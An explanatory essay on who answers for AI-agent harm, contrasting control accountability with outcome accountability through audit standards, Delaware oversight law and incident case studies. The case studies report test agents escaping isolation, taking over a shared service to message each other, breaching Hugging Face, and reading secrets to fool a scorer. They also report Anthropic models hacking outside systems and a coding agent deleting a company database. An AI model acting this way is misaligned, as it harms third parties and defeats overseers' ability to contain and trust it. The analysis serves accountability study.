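# Accountability for controls and accountability for outcomes when AI agents cause harm

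## The two questions and how they come apart

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. When an agent does harm, two questions arise about the organisations behind it. Were the safety controls in place and working, and was the result acceptable? A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as an access limit, a monitor or a human approval step. A party has control accountability if it must answer for whether the required controls were in place and working, and outcome accountability if it must answer for the harm itself, whatever controls were in place. Laws and organisations often assign the two to different people, or excuse a bad result because the required controls were in place and working.

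Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to settle refund claims against its small sellers. The agent can pay claims of up to $200 from the seller's balance on its own. Larger claims go to a human supervisor, and a log records every payment. One weekend, a group of fraudsters submits 1,900 claims of $180 each, with convincing fake photographs of broken goods. The agent pays them all, and by Monday the sellers have lost $342,000. No payment went over the limit without approval, the log is complete, and the supervisor handled the few larger claims properly.

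### Four separate findings

Someone investigating that weekend could make four findings, and they do not stand or fall together.

The controls existed, since the limit was in the payment software, the log was switched on and a supervisor was on duty. Each also operated over the weekend as the marketplace had intended, but they did not prevent the harm.

It is less obvious whether the controls were well designed. A control is well designed if it would meet its objective when people run it as intended. The $200 limit was well designed if the marketplace's written objective was "no refund above $200 without a human decision", but not if it was "stop fraudulent refunds or catch them quickly", because the limit capped single payments and not their total. The judgment therefore depends on how the objective was worded months earlier, usually by someone at the company under investigation.

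A manager who says that the controls worked may mean only that they ran, but the sellers will take this to mean that the controls achieved their purpose.

### How auditors keep them apart

Auditors routinely make these findings separately. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires a listed company's management to state its responsibility for internal controls over financial reporting and to assess every year whether they are effective (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*). The outside auditor must then attest to management's assessment (Congressional Research Service, *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*).

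The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the detailed rules for these audits. Under its *AS 2201*, an auditor tests design by asking whether the controls would meet the company's objectives and catch material errors or fraud if competent people with the right authority ran them as prescribed. The auditor tests operating effectiveness separately, by asking whether the control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so effectively. A supervisor who approves every claim without understanding any of them would fail this second test, even if the approvals were prompt. Asking staff whether a control works provides the weakest evidence and is never enough alone. The auditor gets the strongest evidence by performing the control again.

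A control can operate as designed and still fail because the design is flawed. *What you need to know about the auditor opinion*, a guide from the accounting firm Keiter, gives the example of an employee who reviews a list meant to show everyone with access to a system. The query that produces it wrongly leaves out vendors, so the review cannot achieve its purpose, however carefully the employee reads the list.

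Keiter's example is about SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant examines the controls of a service provider, often a cloud or software business. According to Kahn Litwin's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, a Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period. The PCAOB does not let an auditor treat a design-only report on a supplier as evidence that the supplier's controls operated.

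All of this depends on honest evidence. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup selling automated compliance, in March 2026 of fabricating SOC 2 evidence and steering customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities between its reports to standard industry templates. If the whistleblower is right, some customers held certificates for controls that nobody had properly checked, and IANS notes that those customers may bear the legal exposure.

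Independent checking may also become rarer for financial controls. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, proposed requiring the auditor's attestation for fewer companies. It estimates that 26.7% of registered companies would be newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, estimates that about 81% of domestic companies could go without attestation. Investors in those companies would have to rely on management's own statement that the controls are effective.

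### What an opinion on controls leaves out

The auditor of a listed company gives one opinion on whether the accounts present the company's position fairly, which concerns the outcome, and another on whether the company maintained effective control over its financial reporting. Neither opinion implies the other. The PCAOB requires auditors to test the accounts directly however good the controls look, and it does not allow them to conclude that a control is effective merely because they found no errors in the accounts. A company's accounts can be correct in a year when it has a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that its controls will miss a material misstatement.

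Bad results do count as evidence about controls, though. Under these rules, if the auditor finds a material error that the company's own controls would have missed, that is an indicator of a material weakness. But a clean set of accounts is not enough to show that the controls are effective.

Even a favourable opinion offers only reasonable assurance. The auditor must warn that internal control may not prevent or detect misstatements, and an individual control can count as effective despite occasional deviations.

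A SOC 2 report has no equivalent of the opinion on the accounts. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is a typical example, covering the British cloud-hosting company from August 2024 to July 2025. The auditor gives three opinions: that the company described its system properly, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively. On results, the auditor goes no further than "reasonable assurance" that the company met its commitments to customers. ANS itself identified the risks, stated the controls and chose the criteria. The examination covered security but not the other SOC 2 categories, which are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The refund marketplace could probably get a clean security report for a period that included its bad weekend, because the fraudsters never broke into anything.

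Accountants are now applying these methods to AI. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The AICPA is also revising its SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

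### Four combinations

Put the two questions together, counting controls as working if they existed, were well designed and operated, and four cases result.

| | Outcome acceptable | Outcome unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls working** | Fraudsters try the marketplace and the controls stop them | The controls all run as designed and the sellers still lose $342,000 |
| **Controls not working** | Approval is switched off all weekend, but no fraudster tries | Approval is switched off and fraudsters empty the sellers' balances |

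When the controls failed and the sellers lost money, the same people are accountable for both the controls and the outcome. If no harm followed the failure, the marketplace was lucky, but an auditor would still report the weakness because the PCAOB grades a deficiency by what it could let through, even if nothing has gotten through yet.

The hardest combination is working controls with a bad outcome, because whoever ran the controls can fully account for them but the sellers have still suffered a real loss. The design may have been adequate, and the loss part of the risk that remains under any set of controls. Or the design may have been poor all along, and nobody noticed because everyone had judged it against too narrow an objective. In that case the example belongs in the row below. The two explanations are difficult to tell apart after the event, because people can think of a control that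 would have stopped almost any loss, and almost any company can reply that it met the objectives it set.

### Three ways to split the questions

One way to assign accountability is to have different people answer for the controls and the outcome. The marketplace's compliance officer might answer for whether the limit, log and approval step were running, while the head of customer service answers for the money lost. The compliance officer then has a strong reason to keep the controls running but little reason to ask whether they are the right ones. The head of customer service has a strong reason to ask that, but she can't act on the answer if she has no power to change the controls.

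Another option is to hold one party accountable for both controls and outcomes under separate rules, so that meeting one rule does not excuse failing the other. A regulator could fine the marketplace for a missing log even in a year without fraud, and sellers could recover their losses from the marketplace even if every log was complete.

The remaining option is to reduce or remove a party's liability for the outcome if it shows that it had good controls. In this example, the marketplace would use its records to show this, and the sellers would then recover less or nothing.

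How far controls affect a claim for the loss depends on the type of liability. In negligence, a defendant is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the sellers sued in negligence, the marketplace's records would help its defence, but the court could still decide that a reasonable marketplace would have capped the weekend's total. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. The sellers would have to prove their loss and its cause, and the records would be no defence.

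A safe harbour protects a party from liability if it can show that it had specified controls in place. The rule-maker specifies those controls before any harm happens, whereas in a negligence case a court decides afterwards what care was reasonable. If the required controls were a spending limit, a log and human approval of large payments, the marketplace would be protected if it had all three, even if any sensible fraud investigator would have told it to do more.

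### Why agents strain the split

Many controls assume that a person decides on each action, or at least could. At the marketplace, somebody approved a limit, and the agent made 1,900 refunds within it without anyone approving them. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes AI systems as acting in ways that are neither explicitly programmed nor entirely foreseeable by the developer (the company that builds the model or system, called the "provider" in EU law) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it in its own work). Such behaviour makes it harder to say who chose a particular payment. It also makes a control's design harder to judge, because an auditor tests the design against a list of things that could go wrong, and with an agent that list is never complete.

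In its audit rules, the PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that relies on a person. If nobody has changed the software and the surrounding controls are sound, the auditor may reuse last year's conclusion without repeating the same tests. This is sensible for a program that rejects every payment above a fixed sum, but much less convincing for an AI monitor that judges whether a claim looks honest, because fraudsters can change what they send it while the software stays the same.

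Herbosch argues that AI agents mostly resemble products that tort law already handles, and that the law needs targeted changes rather than a new regime. He also insists that victims differ in how much control they had. A driver who chooses a self-driving car has more control than a patient who does not know that the hospital is using AI. The sellers, who never chose the refund agent, are more like the patient.

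Accountability is also harder to assign when several parties are involved. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before purchases, the user could have refused to let the agent make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the loss.

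Audits follow the same boundaries between firms. In ANS Group's report, the auditor found the controls effective on condition that Microsoft's Azure cloud service and ANS's customers also had effective controls. The auditor did not examine the controls at either. Every firm in a chain could hold an accurate, favourable report like this without anyone having examined how the whole chain behaves. When the customer is a listed company, its own auditor has to check that it carries out the controls its supplier assumed. Other customers may have nobody checking this.

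### Three gaps

Critics of a split may be worried about any of three gaps. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can properly be held responsible, though philosophers disagree about whether any exist. A compensation gap is a harm for which the victim can't get compensation from anyone. An incentive gap is a precaution worth taking that nobody has a reason to take.

Answering one question can leave another open. If the marketplace had been reckless and then went bankrupt, the sellers would know whom to blame but might recover nothing. If a public fund repaid them in full, perhaps nobody would have a reason to add the missing cap on total payments.

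Shavit and colleagues are mainly concerned with incentives. They want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. This is outcome accountability. To decide who is accountable, they propose agreeing on a set of best practices and identifying who fell short of them in a way that failed to prevent the harm. This works well in the case where someone switched off the approval step. It works for the weekend when all the controls ran only if the agreed practices included a cap on total payments. Without that cap, nobody fell short, and the method identifies no one to hold accountable for the $342,000.

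## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, because it had built the models, set up the test and run the controls around it.

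OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release both took part in the breach. The research model did most of the damage.

### The sequence of events

OpenAI tested its models without classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in the versions its customers use. With the filters on, the models would have scored below their true ability. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its deployment safeguards "were intentionally not enabled". It therefore relied on the isolated test environment alone to contain the agents.

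The first signs of trouble came in May. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training were leaving one another messages on a shared internal service by 12 May, and some had reached the internet without permission by 26 May. An internal team saw instances of both around that time.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the same date and decision.

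The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the route it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

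Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked the company, and that the company had closed the way in and informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The software developer Simon Willison, summarising a conference talk that OpenAI gave in August, dates this contact to 16 July.

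OpenAI learned of its own role through a separate alert. On 19 July its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, which the agents were now breaking into as well. Staff investigating the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them while responding to an attacker it had not identified. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Tom's Hardware counted ten days from the weekend of the attack until OpenAI told Hugging Face, but it was nine according to the dates in OpenAI's report.

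### What each control did

| Control | Did it exist? | Was it on? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | Yes | Yes | It blocked direct internet access, and the agents found a way around it |
| Classifiers and other customer safeguards | Yes | No, by choice | Nothing |
| Monitors that read the models' written reasoning | Yes, on other work | No | Nothing |
| Security monitoring | Yes | Yes | It raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
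| Staff response to alerts | Yes | Yes | The run continued after the first alert, testing resumed two days after the second, and staff shut the test down after the third |

OpenAI said it left the classifiers off because they would have spoiled the measurement. That reason doesn't apply to the reasoning monitors, because a monitor that only reads what a model writes and alerts a person doesn't affect the model's score unless someone intervenes. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. The only explanation it gave for the gap in monitoring is that it had historically focused more on internal coding than on research.

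Monitors would have had plenty of evidence to flag. OpenAI's summary of its review, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes one agent that wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized", and then carried on. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI has since studied the incident and expanded its monitoring, so the estimate doesn't settle how well the monitors of early July would have done.

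The isolation is harder to judge. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. On 27 June, it was fair to say that the control's design had looked sound. That defence was much weaker by 7 July, because OpenAI had just seen the same kind of test end with an intruder in control of the shared service. OpenAI fixed the known flaw but kept the service within the agents' reach, and they escaped again in about a day.

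### "The monitor was operating"

On 28 June, an OpenAI manager could truthfully have said that the security monitor was operating. It had detected real activity, and people had investigated and correctly identified the source. An audit that checked only whether the monitor ran and whether somebody reviewed the alert would probably have passed it.

The control was effective if it was meant only to alert people, but not if it was meant to stop agents from leaving the test environment. In that case, the decision that followed the alert was part of the control, and that part failed. An auditor would also ask whether the people making that decision had the authority to stop the run, which is unclear from OpenAI's account. The on-call staff "advised" that the run could go on, and OpenAI does not name who, if anyone, then decided.

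The mistake was perhaps an easy one to make. The agents were taking a hacking test, so an agent probing a network looked much like one doing what the test asked. A responder who stopped every run that looked like hacking would have stopped the whole programme. The agents were also talking to each other through a service meant for something else, which should have stood out, but the team handling the alert was not the one that had seen this in May.

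The same thing happened a week later. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant, although responders had linked it to the alert of 27 June. The people deciding whether to restart the tests therefore lacked information that others at OpenAI had.

Even after the successful alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

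### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes the agents' behaviour largely to how it trained and tested them. Some training runs had rewarded models for getting results by tampering with their surroundings, which made them more likely to do so. The test then gave very persistent models tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

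Most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to convince OpenAI's automated scorer that they had earned those answers honestly. The scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. It has also put its largest planned training run on hold and is writing clearer rules on who may stop a test and who may approve a restart.

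Under a new rule, OpenAI expects responders who get one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, a test continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would probably have required them to pause the run, provided that the alert counted as serious enough.

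A pause in June might not have protected Hugging Face. It would have ended that run and perhaps alerted senior staff to the message board. But the research model had learned its habits in training, and OpenAI might have restarted the test after a partial repair, as it did in July.

### What critics still ask

In its first statement, OpenAI described the break-in at Hugging Face and then said that its own security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate about the alert of 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and disclosed it publicly. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

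Two documents that OpenAI published on the same day differ slightly in wording. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary post says they "should have". The summary post's wording comes close to admitting a lapse, rather than only observing what was possible, so a lawyer for Hugging Face would quote it.

Other critics object to what OpenAI left out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. This matters for accountability because the report covers the decision of 27 June in one sentence, and without the reasons for it, an outsider can't tell a sensible judgment that turned out badly from a careless one. Experts at the research firm IANS also think the report leaves open what standards and governance the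 industry should adopt (*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026).

The outside review could not fill this gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises, covering events from 26 June to 13 July. The sighting in May and the response of 19 July fell outside those dates. METR praised the access it received as an excellent precedent, which it may be for the study of agents, but the public still depends mostly on OpenAI for information about its staff's conduct. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more alarming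 than its details.

Later reporting suggests that warnings reached top executives, not only on-call staff. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times article of 29 September about two employees who had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. If this is right, senior people had heard about the lack of monitoring and accepted the risk. In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported a further public dispute between OpenAI and three former employees over its firing of safety staff involved in the investigation.

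Hugging Face's conduct also warrants scrutiny, though less than OpenAI's. The agents got in partly through flaws in its software, and its tools had produced signals that nobody escalated, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

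### PocketOS: four parties with some of the controls

OpenAI held nearly all the controls that could have contained its agents. By contrast, when a coding agent deleted a database belonging to the software company PocketOS in April 2026, four parties each held some of the controls: PocketOS as the agent's user, the maker of the coding tool, the developer of the underlying model, and the cloud host.

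In an arrangement like this, the user chooses which passwords and systems the agent can reach. The toolmaker decides which actions need a person's approval, and the model developer trains the model to be more or less careful with commands that can't be undone. The cloud host decides whether a deletion needs confirmation and whether a backup survives it. As in Shavit and colleagues' cheesecake example, any one of the four might be able to prevent the loss alone.

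The method of looking for whoever fell short of agreed best practice may point to several parties when a coding agent has access to live data, or to none if the parties never agreed on who should guard against deletion. Unlike Hugging Face, PocketOS had chosen to use an agent, so it could fairly answer for the access it gave that agent. It is harder to see why PocketOS should answer for how the host's deletion command worked, unless it knew or could have found out.

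### Anthropic: finding the harm at all

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed several incidents of its own between July and October 2026. In four of them, Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests, as OpenAI's models had. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

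OpenAI's agents had to defeat the isolation around them, whereas Anthropic's had a gap in their isolation that the people running the tests believed was closed. The testers were wrong about the most basic question, whether the control existed, and a single attempt to reach the internet from inside the test environment might have exposed the error. Anthropic did not fully excuse the models because of the configuration error. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

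Anthropic found some of its incidents only by searching old logs, which had recorded them but which nobody had read in time to act. Hugging Face noticed its intruder and disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew about it. If a victim notices nothing, the developer's own search may be the only way anyone learns of the harm, and a developer that expects to pay for whatever harm it finds has less reason to search.

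### What each firm could have been made to answer for

Of the three developers and users, OpenAI has the longest list of controls to account for. The list includes the sighting in May that did not reach the right people, the advice of 27 June, the restart of 7 July and the absence of reasoning monitors. So far OpenAI has largely decided for itself how to account for these. It wrote the report and set the terms of the outside review, and its safety governance bodies, including a committee of its foundation's board, reviewed the remedies. State attorneys general have also begun to ask questions, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

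Responsibility for the outcome is less settled. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its agents had carried out the attack, helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work. It did not mention compensation in its published accounts. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", but The Record noted that the incident would still raise questions about liability.

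A negligence claim does not require malice. Hugging Face could cite the alert, the warnings to executives and the words "should have". It could also argue that the danger was foreseeable. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that the research group Epoch AI already expected leading models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and hacking benchmarks. OpenAI could reply that it had tested its isolation, that the flaws were unknown and that no group of agents had ever behaved like this.

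Strict liability would make most of that argument unnecessary. Under a safe harbour that required an isolated test environment, a security monitor and staff on call, OpenAI could have shown that it had all three and perhaps owed nothing.

The answers are more scattered in the other two cases. Anthropic could answer for the configuration error and the unread logs, and also for harm to the outside systems its models entered. In the PocketOS case, each of the four parties could answer for its own controls, but PocketOS bore the loss first, whatever the others had done.

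The published accounts do not show who was responsible for some parts of these incidents. No named person or office at OpenAI has answered for letting the June run continue or for leaving the reasoning monitors off. OpenAI's plan to spell out who may stop a test suggests that this was unclear at the time. At PocketOS, nobody clearly had the job of checking how the four sets of controls worked together. Nobody was answering for some of Anthropic's incidents until the company searched its logs, because nobody knew they had happened.

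## Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware company law

OpenAI's top executives reportedly heard, months before the breach, that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Company law has long dealt with the question of when the people at the top must answer for harm that starts far below them. Delaware's rules usually apply to large American companies, because roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there, according to Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank. The company pays for harm where other laws make it liable, but under Delaware law its directors answer only for whether they made an honest effort to oversee the business.

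### A suit on the company's behalf

These cases are derivative suits, in which a shareholder, rather than the person harmed, sues the directors on behalf of the company to recover what it lost through fines, settlements or lost business. Any money recovered goes to the company, so if the refund marketplace's shareholders won such a case, the sellers would get nothing from it.

The board normally decides whether the company sues, which creates a conflict of interest when the directors would be the defendants. So the shareholder must either ask the board to sue and show that it wrongly refused, or give specific facts showing that the directors could not decide impartially. One way is to show that most of them face a substantial likelihood of liability. Many cases end at this stage, before anyone has testified.

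The modern duty comes from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Shareholders of Caremark, a health-care company, sued its directors after a four-year federal investigation into alleged violations of health-care law by employees. In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court had held that directors need not set up "a corporate system of espionage" unless they had cause for suspicion. Allen, the judge, read that ruling narrowly. He reasoned that directors may assume employees are honest but must still make sure that information about legal compliance reaches them.

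Ten years later, Holland (2006), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Stone v. Ritter*, set out two grounds for liability. Either the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or they set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, and so missed problems that needed their attention. On either ground, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

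### A bank whose controls failed

The *Stone* case began with a Ponzi scheme. In 2000, two fraudsters persuaded a Tennessee branch of AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, to hold accounts for their investors. At least one employee suspected something illegal, but the bank missed the federal deadline for reporting suspicious activity. In 2004 AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties.

The bank's board had set up a programme with an officer responsible for the reporting law, a compliance department of 19 professionals and a committee on suspicious activity. A board committee reviewed the programme every quarter. The federal agency that fined the bank still found that the programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The lower court agreed that, with hindsight, the controls were inadequate "beyond question".

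The directors still won, because a reasonable system existed and they had no sign that it was failing. The shareholders had conceded that no warnings had reached the board, and Holland wrote that they were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith". An auditor applying the PCAOB's rules would also have asked whether the controls operated effectively, and AmSouth's plainly had not.

### An ice cream maker whose board heard nothing

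Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company, also had controls. Management had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and an outside food-safety auditor, and government inspectors visited the plants. The laboratory tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Early in 2015, contaminated ice cream killed three people, and Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce.

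According to the shareholder's complaint, management received the test results but did not pass them to the board. The board's minutes for 2014 mention sanitation once, when an executive reported that an outside audit "went well". The trial court dismissed the case because it thought the shareholder was really attacking how well the controls worked, which is not a valid claim under *Caremark*.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) reversed that decision for the Supreme Court. The manuals and inspections showed only that management was following standard requirements. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with essentially one product, but the board allegedly had no food-safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject and no rule requiring management to report on it. These allegations were enough for the case to continue.

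In *Marchand*, Strine required the board's oversight system to exist at board level, but he said explicitly that the court was not examining how effective the system had been. Directors could still largely decide how well it had to work there. Lawyers nonetheless often treat the decision as a much tougher standard.

### Why carelessness is not enough

Delaware lets a company adopt a charter clause that frees its directors from paying it damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, and many companies have one. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Holland classed a knowing failure of oversight as disloyalty, because a director who deliberately neglects a known duty is not acting in the company's interests, so the clause does not protect that director.

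Under such a clause, shareholders have to prove the directors' state of mind. A board that should have noticed a problem and didn't may well have been careless, but its directors owe nothing for carelessness alone. Allen defended this demanding standard on the ground that it would make qualified people more willing to serve as directors, while the remaining threat of liability would still encourage them to do the job in good faith.

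Courts also apply the duty more readily to breaches of law than to business risk. Directors have wide discretion over how much commercial risk to take, but they may not let the company knowingly break the law. A judge can usually tell whether a regulation applied, but deciding whether a bank should have held fewer risky mortgages means second-guessing a business decision. Citigroup's shareholders, for example, lost an oversight case over billions of dollars in subprime losses.

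Cybersecurity is a closer parallel to AI agents. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, recounts a Delaware case that followed hackers' use of the software company SolarWinds to reach its customers. The court accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for online service providers but did not hold the directors liable. The judge observed in 2022 that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although he could imagine an extreme case that might.

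### Boeing, before and after

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's company-law court, allowed the case to proceed. According to Meson's summary of the decision, the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, received no regular safety reports, and failed to act after the first crash. The case settled for a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing and reforms that included a board committee on aerospace safety and at least three directors with relevant expertise.

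In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug's four bolts to repair nearby rivets and never put the bolts back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work. Eight people had minor injuries, and shareholders sued again.

Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the second case in August. The safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the board had discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders spent 95 pages describing reports that they said should have alarmed the directors. Zurn found that many of the reports concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and that others had too little to do with the missing bolts. Directors had also learned that the aviation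 regulator had opened formal actions against Boeing, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what those actions were about.

The reports that were hardest to discount concerned "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. In 2022, management told directors that training and corrective plans were under way. In 2023, it told them that false or faulty stamping had stayed steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn treated this as a problem that management was working on and that did not require the board to step in.

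An auditor would probably have described that as a control not operating effectively. But Zurn had a good reason for caution: if having many safety reports counted against directors, their lawyers would advise them to ask for fewer, and Boeing might end up with a board as poorly informed as the one it had in 2018. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* notes that a separate federal case over Boeing's disclosures is still pending.

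### Officers

Directors' oversight depends heavily on what executives report to them. In January 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within the areas they run, and it refused to dismiss a claim against the company's former head of human resources. On Meson's reading, a chief compliance officer can't satisfy the duty by certifying that a monitoring programme exists without checking that it works.

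That comes closer to operating effectiveness than anything the courts have required of directors. But it is still a duty of good faith, and the claim against an officer belongs to the company. The shareholders in the second Boeing case also sued thirteen officers, and those claims failed with the rest because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue.

### Two trials and a narrower right to records

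Very few oversight claims have reached trial. The trial of Meta's directors and officers, which opened on 16 July 2025, was perhaps the first on such a claim to involve a director of a public company, according to Yehonatan Shiman in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* pages. Shareholders claimed $8 billion over the company's handling of Facebook users' privacy. The parties settled on the second day, so the court did not decide what the directors had known.

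Blue Bell, which is privately held, then became the first company to go through a full oversight trial. In February 2026, former chief executive Paul Kruse testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met every month (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). Later that week, the vice president of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and put the products on sale (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026).

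After the testimony ended, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still considered a win for the directors highly probable, though what they had said about their reporting system had surprised the court. In August the judge challenged Blue Bell's defence but had not yet ruled. According to KWHI's *Judge Challenges Blue Bell’s Defense in Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026), the shareholder's estate puts the company's losses at $346 million, and the directors and officers could be personally liable.

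Shareholders usually build these cases on company records they request before suing. The claim in *Marchand* survived because the minutes did not mention listeria. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to obtain records. They can now generally get formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, but can get emails and other informal records only in limited circumstances, for example when no minutes exist.

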